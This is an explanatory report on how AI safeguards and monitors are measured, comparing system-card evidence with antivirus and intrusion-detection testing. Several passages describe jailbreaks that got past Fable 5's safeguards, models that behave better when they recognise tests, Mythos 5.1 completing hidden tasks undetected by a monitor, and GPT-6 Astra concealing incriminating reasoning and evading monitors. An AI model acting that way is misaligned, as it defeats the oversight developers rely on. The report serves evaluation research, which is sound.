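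The offline results include the catch rates by race mentioned earlier, about 61.3% for abuse images tagged as showing Black children and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. Out of 1,000 images from each group, the classifier would miss 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups, a difference of 2.5 to four times. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if only 100 test images had been tagged as Black, the margin of error on the 61.3% would be about ten points, and the smallest gap is 23 points. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the figures describe real protection only if the test set is realistic, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

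Such a gap could go unnoticed in use. Suppose a platform received 1,000 abuse images of Black children and 1,000 of children in a group with a 90% catch rate. It would record 613 images of the first group and 900 of the second, and staff might conclude that abuse of Black children was less common. If engineers then retrained the classifier on the flagged images, the training data would include fewer images of Black children, the group it already recognised worst. The offline test revealed the gap because its labels did not depend on what this classifier flagged.

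The model card, which OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier to describe it, also covers an online evaluation. In it, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. The estimate mentioned earlier, of 48% fewer flags for about as many abusive images, comes from this comparison.

This is strong evidence that the new classifier would save reviewers time. But it shows only that the two tools catch about the same number of abusive images, not what share of all abusive images they catch. Suppose each tool found 300. Each would have a catch rate of 75% if users had uploaded 400 abusive images, but only 10% if they had uploaded 3,000. Counting the abusive images that both tools found would allow a two-detector estimate of the total. If 240 of each tool's 300 images were also found by the other, for example, the estimated total would be about 375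 and each catch rate about 80%. If the tools tended to miss the same images, this method would underestimate the total and overestimate the catch rates.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports a result from each. The 72% precision mentioned earlier excludes lower-confidence flags and comes from fal, which hosts image and video models. The 90% catch rate for drawings and animations comes from SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, and covers only cases the company already knew about. At the video service invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier, so it is neither a precision nor a catch rate.

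ROOST says the model card is open about several weaknesses, though ROOST had an interest in the launch because its review tool offers the classifier. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card also explains why precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of such classifiers, and ROOST has begun research into their accuracy. A shared test would show whether other classifiers have the same racial gap. Each platform would still have to estimate its own misses, because its users and their uploads differ from the test set.

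### Drift and overloaded reviewers

A catch rate measured in use can soon go out of date because of drift, which is a change in a safeguard's performance caused by a change in traffic rather than in the safeguard itself. For example, a service may gain users in a new country, or a new image generator may produce pictures unlike any in the training data. ROOST describes a steady supply of new child abuse material, some from the blackmail of children and some from AI image generators, all of which a classifier trained on past cases has to recognise.

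A safeguard can also change how people use the service. When OpenAI released its classifier, it announced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abuse material and direct people to help. OpenAI also deletes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. If the number of flags then falls, some people may have stopped looking for the material, as OpenAI hopes, while others may have moved to another service or learnt what to avoid typing. Audits before and after the change could show whether more harm was getting past the classifier, but not what happened to the people who left.

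Small audits are poor at detecting drift. If experts find five misses in 10,000 conversations in March and ten in another 10,000 in June, the miss rate may have doubled. But even if the rate had not changed, at least ten of the 15 misses would fall in June about 15% of the time. A split of 50 and 100 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but finding that many misses would take audits ten times as large.

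The developer can also watch for changes in the filter's scores, which takes less work. If the share of conversations scoring just below the threshold doubles in a week, the traffic has changed, and the developer can audit those conversations next. This method misses new kinds of harm that the filter scores very low.

Overloaded reviewers can reduce the overall catch rate even if the filter works as before. In the audit example, the filter flagged 1,000 conversations, of which 600 were harmful. If staff have time to review only 500 flags and take them in random order, they will find about 300 of the roughly 1,100 harmful conversations in total. The filter and reviewers together then catch 27%, although the filter's own rate is still 55%. Staff would find more if they started with the highest-scoring flags.

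When a team can't review every flagged image, reducing false alarms can help it find more abuse. Suppose a team can review 520 images a day, and its old classifier flags 1,000, of which 300 are abusive. If the team reviews them in random order, it will find about 156 of the abusive images. If a new classifier flags only 520 images, including just as many abusive ones, the team can find all 300. That is almost twice as much abuse, even though the classifier's catch rate is the same.

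Overload also distorts the measurements. Hurried reviewers may dismiss real harm as a false alarm, which lowers the number of confirmed cases and the filter's apparent precision. A manager who sees those figures may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the filter will then miss more harm. Planting known harmful cases in the review queue can reveal the problem. If reviewers recognised 95% of them in March and 70% in June, the developer should look at the reviewers' workload before adjusting the filter.

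### Models that recognise tests

Tests of agents and their monitors are also less reliable if the AI can tell it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and if that suspicion makes them behave better, the results will be too favourable.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and classifies 95% of test tasks correctly. In 1,000 test tasks, it would classify 50 as real. The chance that it behaves well in all 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. In that case, the developer would have 1,000 clean results, and the rule of three would put the rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%, although the true rate in use could be 1%.

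The concern is a model that can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in them. A model that voices suspicion of a test may not be doing this. It may only be considering the possibility, or it may believe it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. If it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion does not make its behaviour in tests any less typical.

Whether a safeguard can recognize a test hardly matters for a simple classifier, which scores text without reasoning about why it received it. It matters more for a monitor that is itself a capable language model, because the monitor might examine an obviously artificial case more carefully than a real one. This concern also applies to Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations.

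OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether models recognise tests, together with external validity, which is whether test results carry over to other settings. Besides fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment and has auditors look for misaligned behaviour. Simulations built from real tasks should be harder to recognise than invented scenarios. A developer can check whether a model recognises them by mixing simulated and real tasks and asking the model to sort them. If it sorts only about half of an even mixture correctly, it probably cannot tell them apart, but if it sorts 90% correctly, good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

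## What evidence do AI developers publish?

Developers report most of their safeguard tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. A card can run to more than 200 pages, and readers have to check what each figure measures to judge how much harm the safeguards will stop. Many tests are run on the model without its filters, some use an earlier version of the filters, and some repeat a few questions in thousands of wordings.

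### Four releases compared

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accompanied Claude Opus 4. SC Media summarised the tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared that September. Fable is the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply to use the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

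| Model | Harm stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Test cases | Red-teaming | Coverage or later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.7% of disguised biology questions | No figure for ordinary traffic | 10,000 versions of 25 questions | 339 people, on earlier filters | Effective public jailbreaks expected on at most one day in five to ten |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.6% of automated attacks | More than for earlier models, by design | Mostly simple hacking tasks | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Bypass reported within three days |
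| Claude Fable 5.1 | Top score on cyber-misuse examples | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | Partly real traffic, labelled by AI | 74 hours by one outside team, 6,700 prompts by another | All traffic screened for cyber misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% of attacks planted in outside content | Fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult real conversations and AI-written attacks | Internal and external | All tool use monitored for misalignment |

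The table contains no catch rates on live traffic. The 99.7% for Opus 4 comes closest to the catch rates discussed earlier, but it comes from only 25 questions, each in about 400 versions. The filters missed roughly 30 of the 10,000 versions. If all 30 were versions of one question, about one in 13 attempts at that question would succeed.

The result for Fable 5 comes from an automated attacker that could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5 and in 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the new safeguards made a large difference. Anthropic warned that most of the tasks were simpler than real cyberattacks. In a public bounty, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks.

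Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. By 12 June, the American government had learnt that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The government then placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

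Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This result covers only one known technique. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic also reported that American government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The testers could still be right even though someone found a bypass within three days, because the bypass was narrow and the bounty's main result concerned universal jailbreaks.

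Such a bypass would rate low on Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks. The rating, from 0 to 4, depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it leads to a working attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing is normally rated 0. Anthropic uses a software flaw from 2021 to illustrate how the same jailbreak can go from serious to harmless once other tools can do as much. Rating jailbreaks against other tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also means that Anthropic's statement that it has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 depends partly on what those tools can do.

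Fable 5.1's score on cyber misuse is already the maximum, so the test can't show whether the next version of the classifier is better. Anthropic's measurements of wrongly blocked requests are more informative because they use real programming sessions, although an AI system decided which sessions were harmless. Anthropic took its test cases for requests to find software vulnerabilities from traffic that its own monitoring probes had flagged, so the test leaves out any such requests the probes missed.

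Trajectory Labs, one of the two outside teams in the table, reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one of these was permitted work and six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. Anthropic could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone. Until then, the four cases should count in an estimate of risk, because real attackers can also use two models.

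The same card shows how much a result can depend on the interface. Without the production filters, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and 99.53% on Anthropic's website, where the model also receives safety instructions. That is about 533 harmful responses per 10,000 harmful requests through the API and 47 on the website. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, so many of the 533 may do little harm, but a company that builds on the API should not rely on the website's figure.

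OpenAI likewise ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the production filters. Half of the fixed attacks came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, which helps to rule out memorisation. In a separate test with adaptive attackers, OpenAI plotted the results against the number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. This is more useful than an average, which can hide the risk from repeated attempts. In the prompt-injection tests, for example, resistance to instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%, so failures fell 18-fold. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

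OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. Astra may have misbehaved less, but the card also reports that it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, so some misbehaviour may have gone unflagged. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

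### Anthropic's ASL-3 argument

Most system cards list results without showing how they support a decision. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is unusual because it argues from a written standard to a conclusion. The standard is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

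Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. The filters at first covered only biological weapons.

The standard required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous capabilities. It also set seven criteria:

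- a convincing account of the threats
- several layers of defence
- red-teaming
- quick repairs
- monitoring
- controls on trusted users
- protection when other companies host the model

Anthropic argued that nobody could reliably quantify the risk, so it interpreted the overall requirement qualitatively. It would identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way.

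Much of the argument depends on this interpretation. The red-teaming criterion requires evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but a significant obstacle can still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance of success. Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings were possible but considered them out of proportion to the risk. Because Anthropic published its interpretation, readers can at least disagree with it, which they could not do if Anthropic had only announced that it met the standard.

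The argument then depends on Anthropic's conclusion, reached after consulting biosecurity experts, that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, the novice would need a universal jailbreak that also left the answers accurate and detailed. If such jailbreaks are hard to find and Anthropic blocks them quickly, the novice will lose access before finishing. But someone who could get a good plan in one afternoon and carry it out alone would not need lasting access. Anthropic considered this case less likely and left it out of the main analysis, but said it was not confident about how likely it was.

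The evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find came mainly from the public challenge of February 2025. Four of the 339 participants, or about 1%, answered every question, and each needed at least 33 hours. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, so at most 112 of them could have spent 33 hours or more. The success rate among those who persisted that long was therefore at least 3.6%.

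Anthropic also used the challenge to argue that jailbreaks make answers worse. It compared the detail in successful participants' answers with that in an unprotected model's answers. Across the eight questions, the participants' answers scored about 69% as high on average. On one question they scored slightly higher, although the report describes the unprotected model's scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic pointed out that participants moved to the next question as soon as an answer passed, so their scores may understate how much detail they could have got.

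A small experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence on this point. The company asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight also had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both others. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.

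This experiment provides rare evidence about help with a harmful task, rather than about blocked messages. But with eight people per group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, so it could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

Neither the challenge nor the earlier bounty tested the filters that Anthropic planned to release. Those filters were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. It therefore ran automated tests, in which the new filters blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the bounty. The attackers had not adapted to the new filters, so this result shows an improvement only against old attacks.

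The filters also blocked 64.6% of one public set of biology questions and 72.3% of another, but these results are harder to interpret. Anthropic did not expect 100%, because the makers of both sets had left out the most dangerous questions. The remaining questions have no labels showing which ones the filters should block, so nobody can tell whether a higher figure would mean more harmful questions blocked or more false alarms.

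To show that it could fix weaknesses quickly, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data and tested it on the second half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying a new classifier can take days. The share of questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The data came from a single programme, so many of the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic reports a smaller benefit against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

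From this, Anthropic predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. If each lasted five days, there would be seven to 15 a year, and a novice who needed months of help would keep losing access. But a single jailbreak that lasted 37 days would give the same yearly total as seven short ones and be much more useful to an attacker. The prediction therefore also needs a limit on the longest period of continuous access.

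In a footnote to the prediction, Anthropic wrote that a period with the filters down would be somewhat worse than one with a jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. The eleven months without filters on its contractor platforms count against that expectation. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but Anthropic had promised in the report to keep an inventory of deployed models and check that the safeguards were working on each product.

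The published version of the report omits details of Anthropic's threat models and its evidence about models hosted by other companies, so outsiders cannot fully check two of the seven criteria. The rest of the report supports the claim that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. It provides weaker support for the claim that the remaining risk was acceptable, because that claim depends on the withheld details of the threat models and on Anthropic's own interpretation of "robust".

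### How the test has changed

In its 2026 documents, Anthropic puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument about risk from misaligned models into eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Each system card then updates these claims for the new model. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

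The September card shows how an update works. In one test, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete hidden tasks without being caught by Anthropic's monitor. It succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both conditions against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at deployment.

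Such comparisons show whether monitors are keeping up with models. But if each new model is allowed to be slightly worse than one the company has already accepted, the risk can grow over many releases without any of them failing the test. A fixed limit, such as "no more than 20% undetected", would prevent that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological capabilities, which help determine how much protection a model needs. He agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have crossed the threshold.

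OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also ties safeguards to levels of capability. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which activated extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone cause harm. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, where the framework requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI paused internal work that lacked these safeguards, and the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

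### AI Lab Watch's criticism

Within a few months in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began relying on safeguards against biological weapons to justify releasing their strongest models. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, described this change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* and found that the published evidence varied greatly.

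AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence, though not a complete safety case. It judged that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about the safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind did not report whether classifiers blocked dangerous answers, or how well they worked. For Grok 4, xAI said that it used "filters" without describing them. It also reported that without these filters the model answered none of a set of harmful requests, or 1% of them with a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch doubted this because Grok answered direct requests about making a nerve agent, but it allowed that xAI might have deliberately made its safeguards narrow.

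Another of its objections was that even if safeguards were adequate when switched on, readers could not tell whether they were always on. The incidents on Anthropic's contractor platforms and at Hugging Face support this objection. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the evaluation ran without them.

The 2026 cards partly address the objection. OpenAI says it monitors all tool use by Astra, internally and in its products, for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says a probe screens all Fable 5.1 traffic for cyber misuse. These are clear claims about coverage, and comparing request logs with monitoring logs could confirm them. The cards also describe outside testing in more detail than the xAI and Google DeepMind documents that AI Lab Watch criticised.

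AI Lab Watch considered misuse through companies' own products a smaller problem than theft of the model itself. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without any filter, so claims about filters also depend on claims about security. AI Lab Watch found xAI's claim to be secure against determined non-state thieves very implausible and complained that OpenAI did not say which attackers it could keep out. Anthropic claimed strong protection, but shortly before the standard took effect it excluded many insiders from that claim. AI Lab Watch also objected that OpenAI's plan for misaligned models offered both reasonable and confused ways to show that a system was safe, and expected the company to rely on the confused ones.

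### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic says it redacts parts of its safeguards report because some details could help attackers, some are company secrets, and some analyses are still preliminary. It also withholds details of the biological threats that worry it most, to avoid encouraging people to attempt them. It leaves out details of its arrangements with companies that host its models, citing confidentiality.

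The concern about attackers is well founded, since the study of twelve published defences found that an automated attack did better when it had information about how a defence worked. Training examples, exact thresholds and transcripts of successful jailbreaks could save an attacker work. Publishing a list of the biological steps that a filter is designed to detect would be worse, because a novice might learn from it which steps matter.

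The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding everything. An attacker learns almost nothing about how to get past a filter from its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, the number of test cases, who labelled them or the confidence interval. Coverage is more sensitive. Saying "We examine 98% of traffic" reveals little, but identifying the unexamined 2% would show misusers where to go. A developer can publish the overall percentage and wait to describe the gap until it has closed it.

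Publishing separate results for each type of harm or language carries some risk. If a company reported that its filter caught 95% of harmful requests in English and 60% in another language, some attackers would switch languages. But attackers could also discover this gap with a few dozen attempts, whereas customers and researchers may never run that test. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for flaws that take experts months to find than for flaws that are easy to find. A developer can also delay publication until it has repaired a flaw.

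Anthropic's practice shows that developers can disclose a good deal. It has published block rates and the known weaknesses of its tests. With Fable 5, it also listed dozens of cyber activities that its classifiers should block or allow. An attacker could consult that list, but outside testers need it to tell a missed attack from a request that Anthropic meant to allow.

Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish. Developers can still show it to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential, as Anthropic did when it let American government researchers test Fable 5's safeguards. The public has to rely on those researchers' conclusion that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to interpret without knowing what they tried, for how long, and what they would have counted as a failure. Publishing those three facts would not require revealing any successful attack.

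## How does the security industry test its products?

Independent laboratories test antivirus software, so buyers don't have to rely on the detection rate a vendor claims. The laboratories install the same products that customers use, attack them with real malware several times a year, and publish both the misses and the false alarms. The industry argued for years about how to run such tests fairly, and some of its methods depend on features of malware that harmful requests to an AI system don't share.

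### Antivirus tests

In March 2026, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files. According to its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), it used data on current infections to choose recent, widespread malware. It also grouped variants so that near-copies of one program would not fill the test set. Reworded versions of one question can fill an AI test set in the same way. The laboratory started with slightly more files than it needed and removed some that every product had caught, beginning with the oldest.

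Each product scanned the files with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran every file that had escaped the scans, because some products recognise malware only by its behaviour. They counted a miss if the product did not prevent or reverse all of the file's changes to the computer within a set time. Panda's product detected only 56.1% of the files offline and 88.2% online, but it stopped 99.17% of all the files once the testers ran the rest.

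The average product stopped 99.79% of the real malware. Malwarebytes stopped 99.59%, though its product does not always flag the harmless EICAR file. Six of the results show how the laboratory combines misses and false alarms when it gives awards, which are, from lowest to highest, Tested, Standard, Advanced and Advanced+.

| Product | Missed, out of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
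| F-Secure | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 83 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure tied for the fewest misses but did not get the top award because of its false alarms. AV-Comparatives lowered the awards of eight products for this reason. The difference between two misses and seven is also small. If two equally good products missed nine files between them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The laboratory therefore groups products with similar results, and F-Secure and Microsoft are in the same group.

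AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) says the false-alarm test is also meant to stop vendors from tuning their products only to do well on malware. The laboratory tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers an award. Some vendors argue that a wrongly flagged file was too new, that few of their customers use it, or that it must be malware because other products flag it too. AV-Comparatives rejects these arguments and says that vendors increasingly copy one another's verdicts. An AI developer that uses another classifier's labels as its reference standard similarly risks copying that classifier's mistakes. The laboratory reports each product's false-alarm count but not the number of clean files scanned, so readers can compare products but cannot calculate a false-positive rate.

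The testers stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and gave the products their latest updates before testing in March, so vendors had about a month to identify even the newest files. The 99.79% catch rate is for recent malware, and the rate for malware on the day it appears may be lower.

A second kind of test uses live web addresses that spread malware. AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of addresses a year, according to its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026). It discards many because they duplicate others, are not clearly malicious, disappear during the test or cannot infect an up-to-date computer. That leaves about 200 cases for two months of testing.

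In the spring 2026 test of 16 business products, Bitdefender and Elastic each blocked all 200 cases, and the lowest score was 95.5%. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 200 cases is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 1.5%. JStories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that after two more months and 400 cases, Bitdefender and Elastic had both fallen to 99.8%, or about one miss each.

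The business tests also show how much protection depends on settings. According to AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), vendors configure their own products, and CrowdStrike chose a maximum setting called "Extra Aggressive". The laboratory publishes the changes and requires vendors to use the same configuration for the protection and speed tests. It warns that some business products come with every protection switched off, so customers who keep those defaults get none of the measured protection. The laboratory gives half credit when a product asks the user what to do and the wrong choice would let the malware in. Sophos blocked 195 cases and left two to the user, for a score of 98%.

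The German laboratory AV-TEST gives products up to six points each for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability. The usability score depends mainly on false alarms. In May and June 2026, AV-TEST tested products against 224 samples of new malware and 11,772 samples of widespread malware. AV-TEST (2026) lists industry averages for protection of 99.9% and 100%, respectively, which make it hard to tell good products apart.

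One response is to raise the pass mark. AVLab, a Polish laboratory that gathers live samples from threat feeds, decoy computers and online groups, raised its pass mark from 99% to 99.6% in January (*Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test*, 2026). Another response is to make the attacks harder. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 business products passed that year's test, which used more elaborate attacks.

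### Who controls the test

Antivirus laboratories earn money from the companies they test, which creates conflicts of interest. Elastic, a security vendor, lists several, paraphrasing a president of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). A vendor may pay for a test of its own product or a competitor's, supply malware samples for it, or influence the result while the test is running. A tester may also use an unwilling vendor's product in a way the vendor never intended.

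According to an article that Low (2017) reposted, the vendor Cylance accused some testers of being "pay-to-play" and of deliberately using old or pirated copies of its software. Cylance then ran its own comparisons, which at least one competitor called unfair. An officer of Panda Security said there were many ways to "poison a test".

Vendors and testers founded AMTSO in 2008 to deal with such problems. Its early principles require testers to check that their samples really are malicious and to disclose relationships that could influence them. According to eWeek, the principles also forbid testers to create new malware for a test, although testers may modify existing malware. AMTSO's members adopted a full standard in May 2018. Under the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a tester publishes its plan in advance, notifies the vendors, discloses its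 funding and lets vendors comment on the results. AMTSO lists the tests publicly, and an entry dated 30 January 2026 names the eight vendors in a test by the laboratory MRG Effitas.

The standard makes it harder to hide an unfair procedure, but a tester can follow it and still choose easy samples. Vendors also helped write the rules for testing their own products. The testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several vendors in 2018, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing. A court dismissed the antitrust claims against AMTSO in August 2019.

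Some vendor involvement improves a test. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a round in which vendors disputed 38 samples and the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes. All the disputed files had done something suspicious, so the correct label was debatable. The corrections did not change any product's award, but an AI laboratory would need a similar procedure, probably with many more disputes.

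### MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, an American nonprofit, tests endpoint detection and response software, which watches an organisation's computers for signs of an intruder. Since 2019 it has used ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to replay the known behaviour of real attack groups. The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff and exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group.

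MITRE's results show which steps of an attack a product detected, how much detail it gave defenders about each step and whether it blocked the attacker. MITRE also looks at false alarms, and in 2024 it began recording the number of alerts. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates that year.

MITRE (2025) says it does not rank vendors because organisations should decide which product suits their needs. A company with a large security team may want a detailed alert for every step, while a small one may prefer a product that blocks more and raises fewer alerts. To produce a single ranking, MITRE would have to assume one of these preferences.

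Vendors produce their own rankings anyway. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) announced that Cybereason had achieved the best results in the evaluations' history. Sophos advertised its "best-ever results" in the 2025 round, although MITRE advises against comparing rounds because it changes the attacks so much each year. Palo Alto Networks (2025) wrote that its product had detected 100% of techniques in two successive rounds. That is the detection rate for the steps MITRE replayed, and by itself it doesn't show how many false alarms the product raised or whether it would have stopped the attack. Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester, quoted in SecurityWeek, warned that vendors who claim 100% are probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a contest.

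Participation in MITRE's evaluations has fallen from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on developing their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports other possible reasons. MITRE's Charles Clancy conceded that the test may have become too hard, and that MITRE had allowed its forum for discussing each year's aims with vendors to lapse. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that consumed huge resources for publicity.

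These explanations may all be partly true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. But when participation is voluntary, a vendor that expects an embarrassing result can decline and give the same reason as one that is simply busy. The published results cover only the vendors that chose to take part, which may not be typical of the market.

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and other large vendors have since joined PIVOT, a new British programme run by the laboratory SE Labs. Its testers imitate known attack groups and follow each attack to the end. They distinguish products that only notice an attack from those that interrupt it before it does serious harm. Analysts at the research firms Forrester and Gartner will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January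 2027.

### The DARPA tests

The earliest large comparison of intrusion detectors used artificial traffic, and its weaknesses are a warning to anyone who tests AI safeguards on invented conversations. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test these detectors, which look for attacks on a network. Recordings of real traffic would have raised privacy and security problems, so the laboratory generated traffic for an imaginary air force base and inserted attacks.

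*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round. Eight research groups took part, and the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, which seems few enough for one person to handle.

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that such figures would hold on a real network. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, which concentrates on the 1998 round, he objected that the laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent data, such as malformed messages and sudden floods from badly written software, which a detector may mistake for attacks. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including such data.

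The imaginary base also had very little network traffic. On four days that McHugh checked, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. A detector that raises ten false alarms a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise about 1,000 a day on a network with the same mix of traffic but 100 times as much of it.

The test's mix of attacks distorted the overall detection rate. In the 1998 data, 64 of the 311 attacks were probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, but on real networks probes were by far the most common kind of attack. A detector that caught only probes would score 21% on the test, and one that caught everything except probes would score 79%. On a network where nine in ten attacks were probes, the first would catch 90% of attacks and the second 10%.

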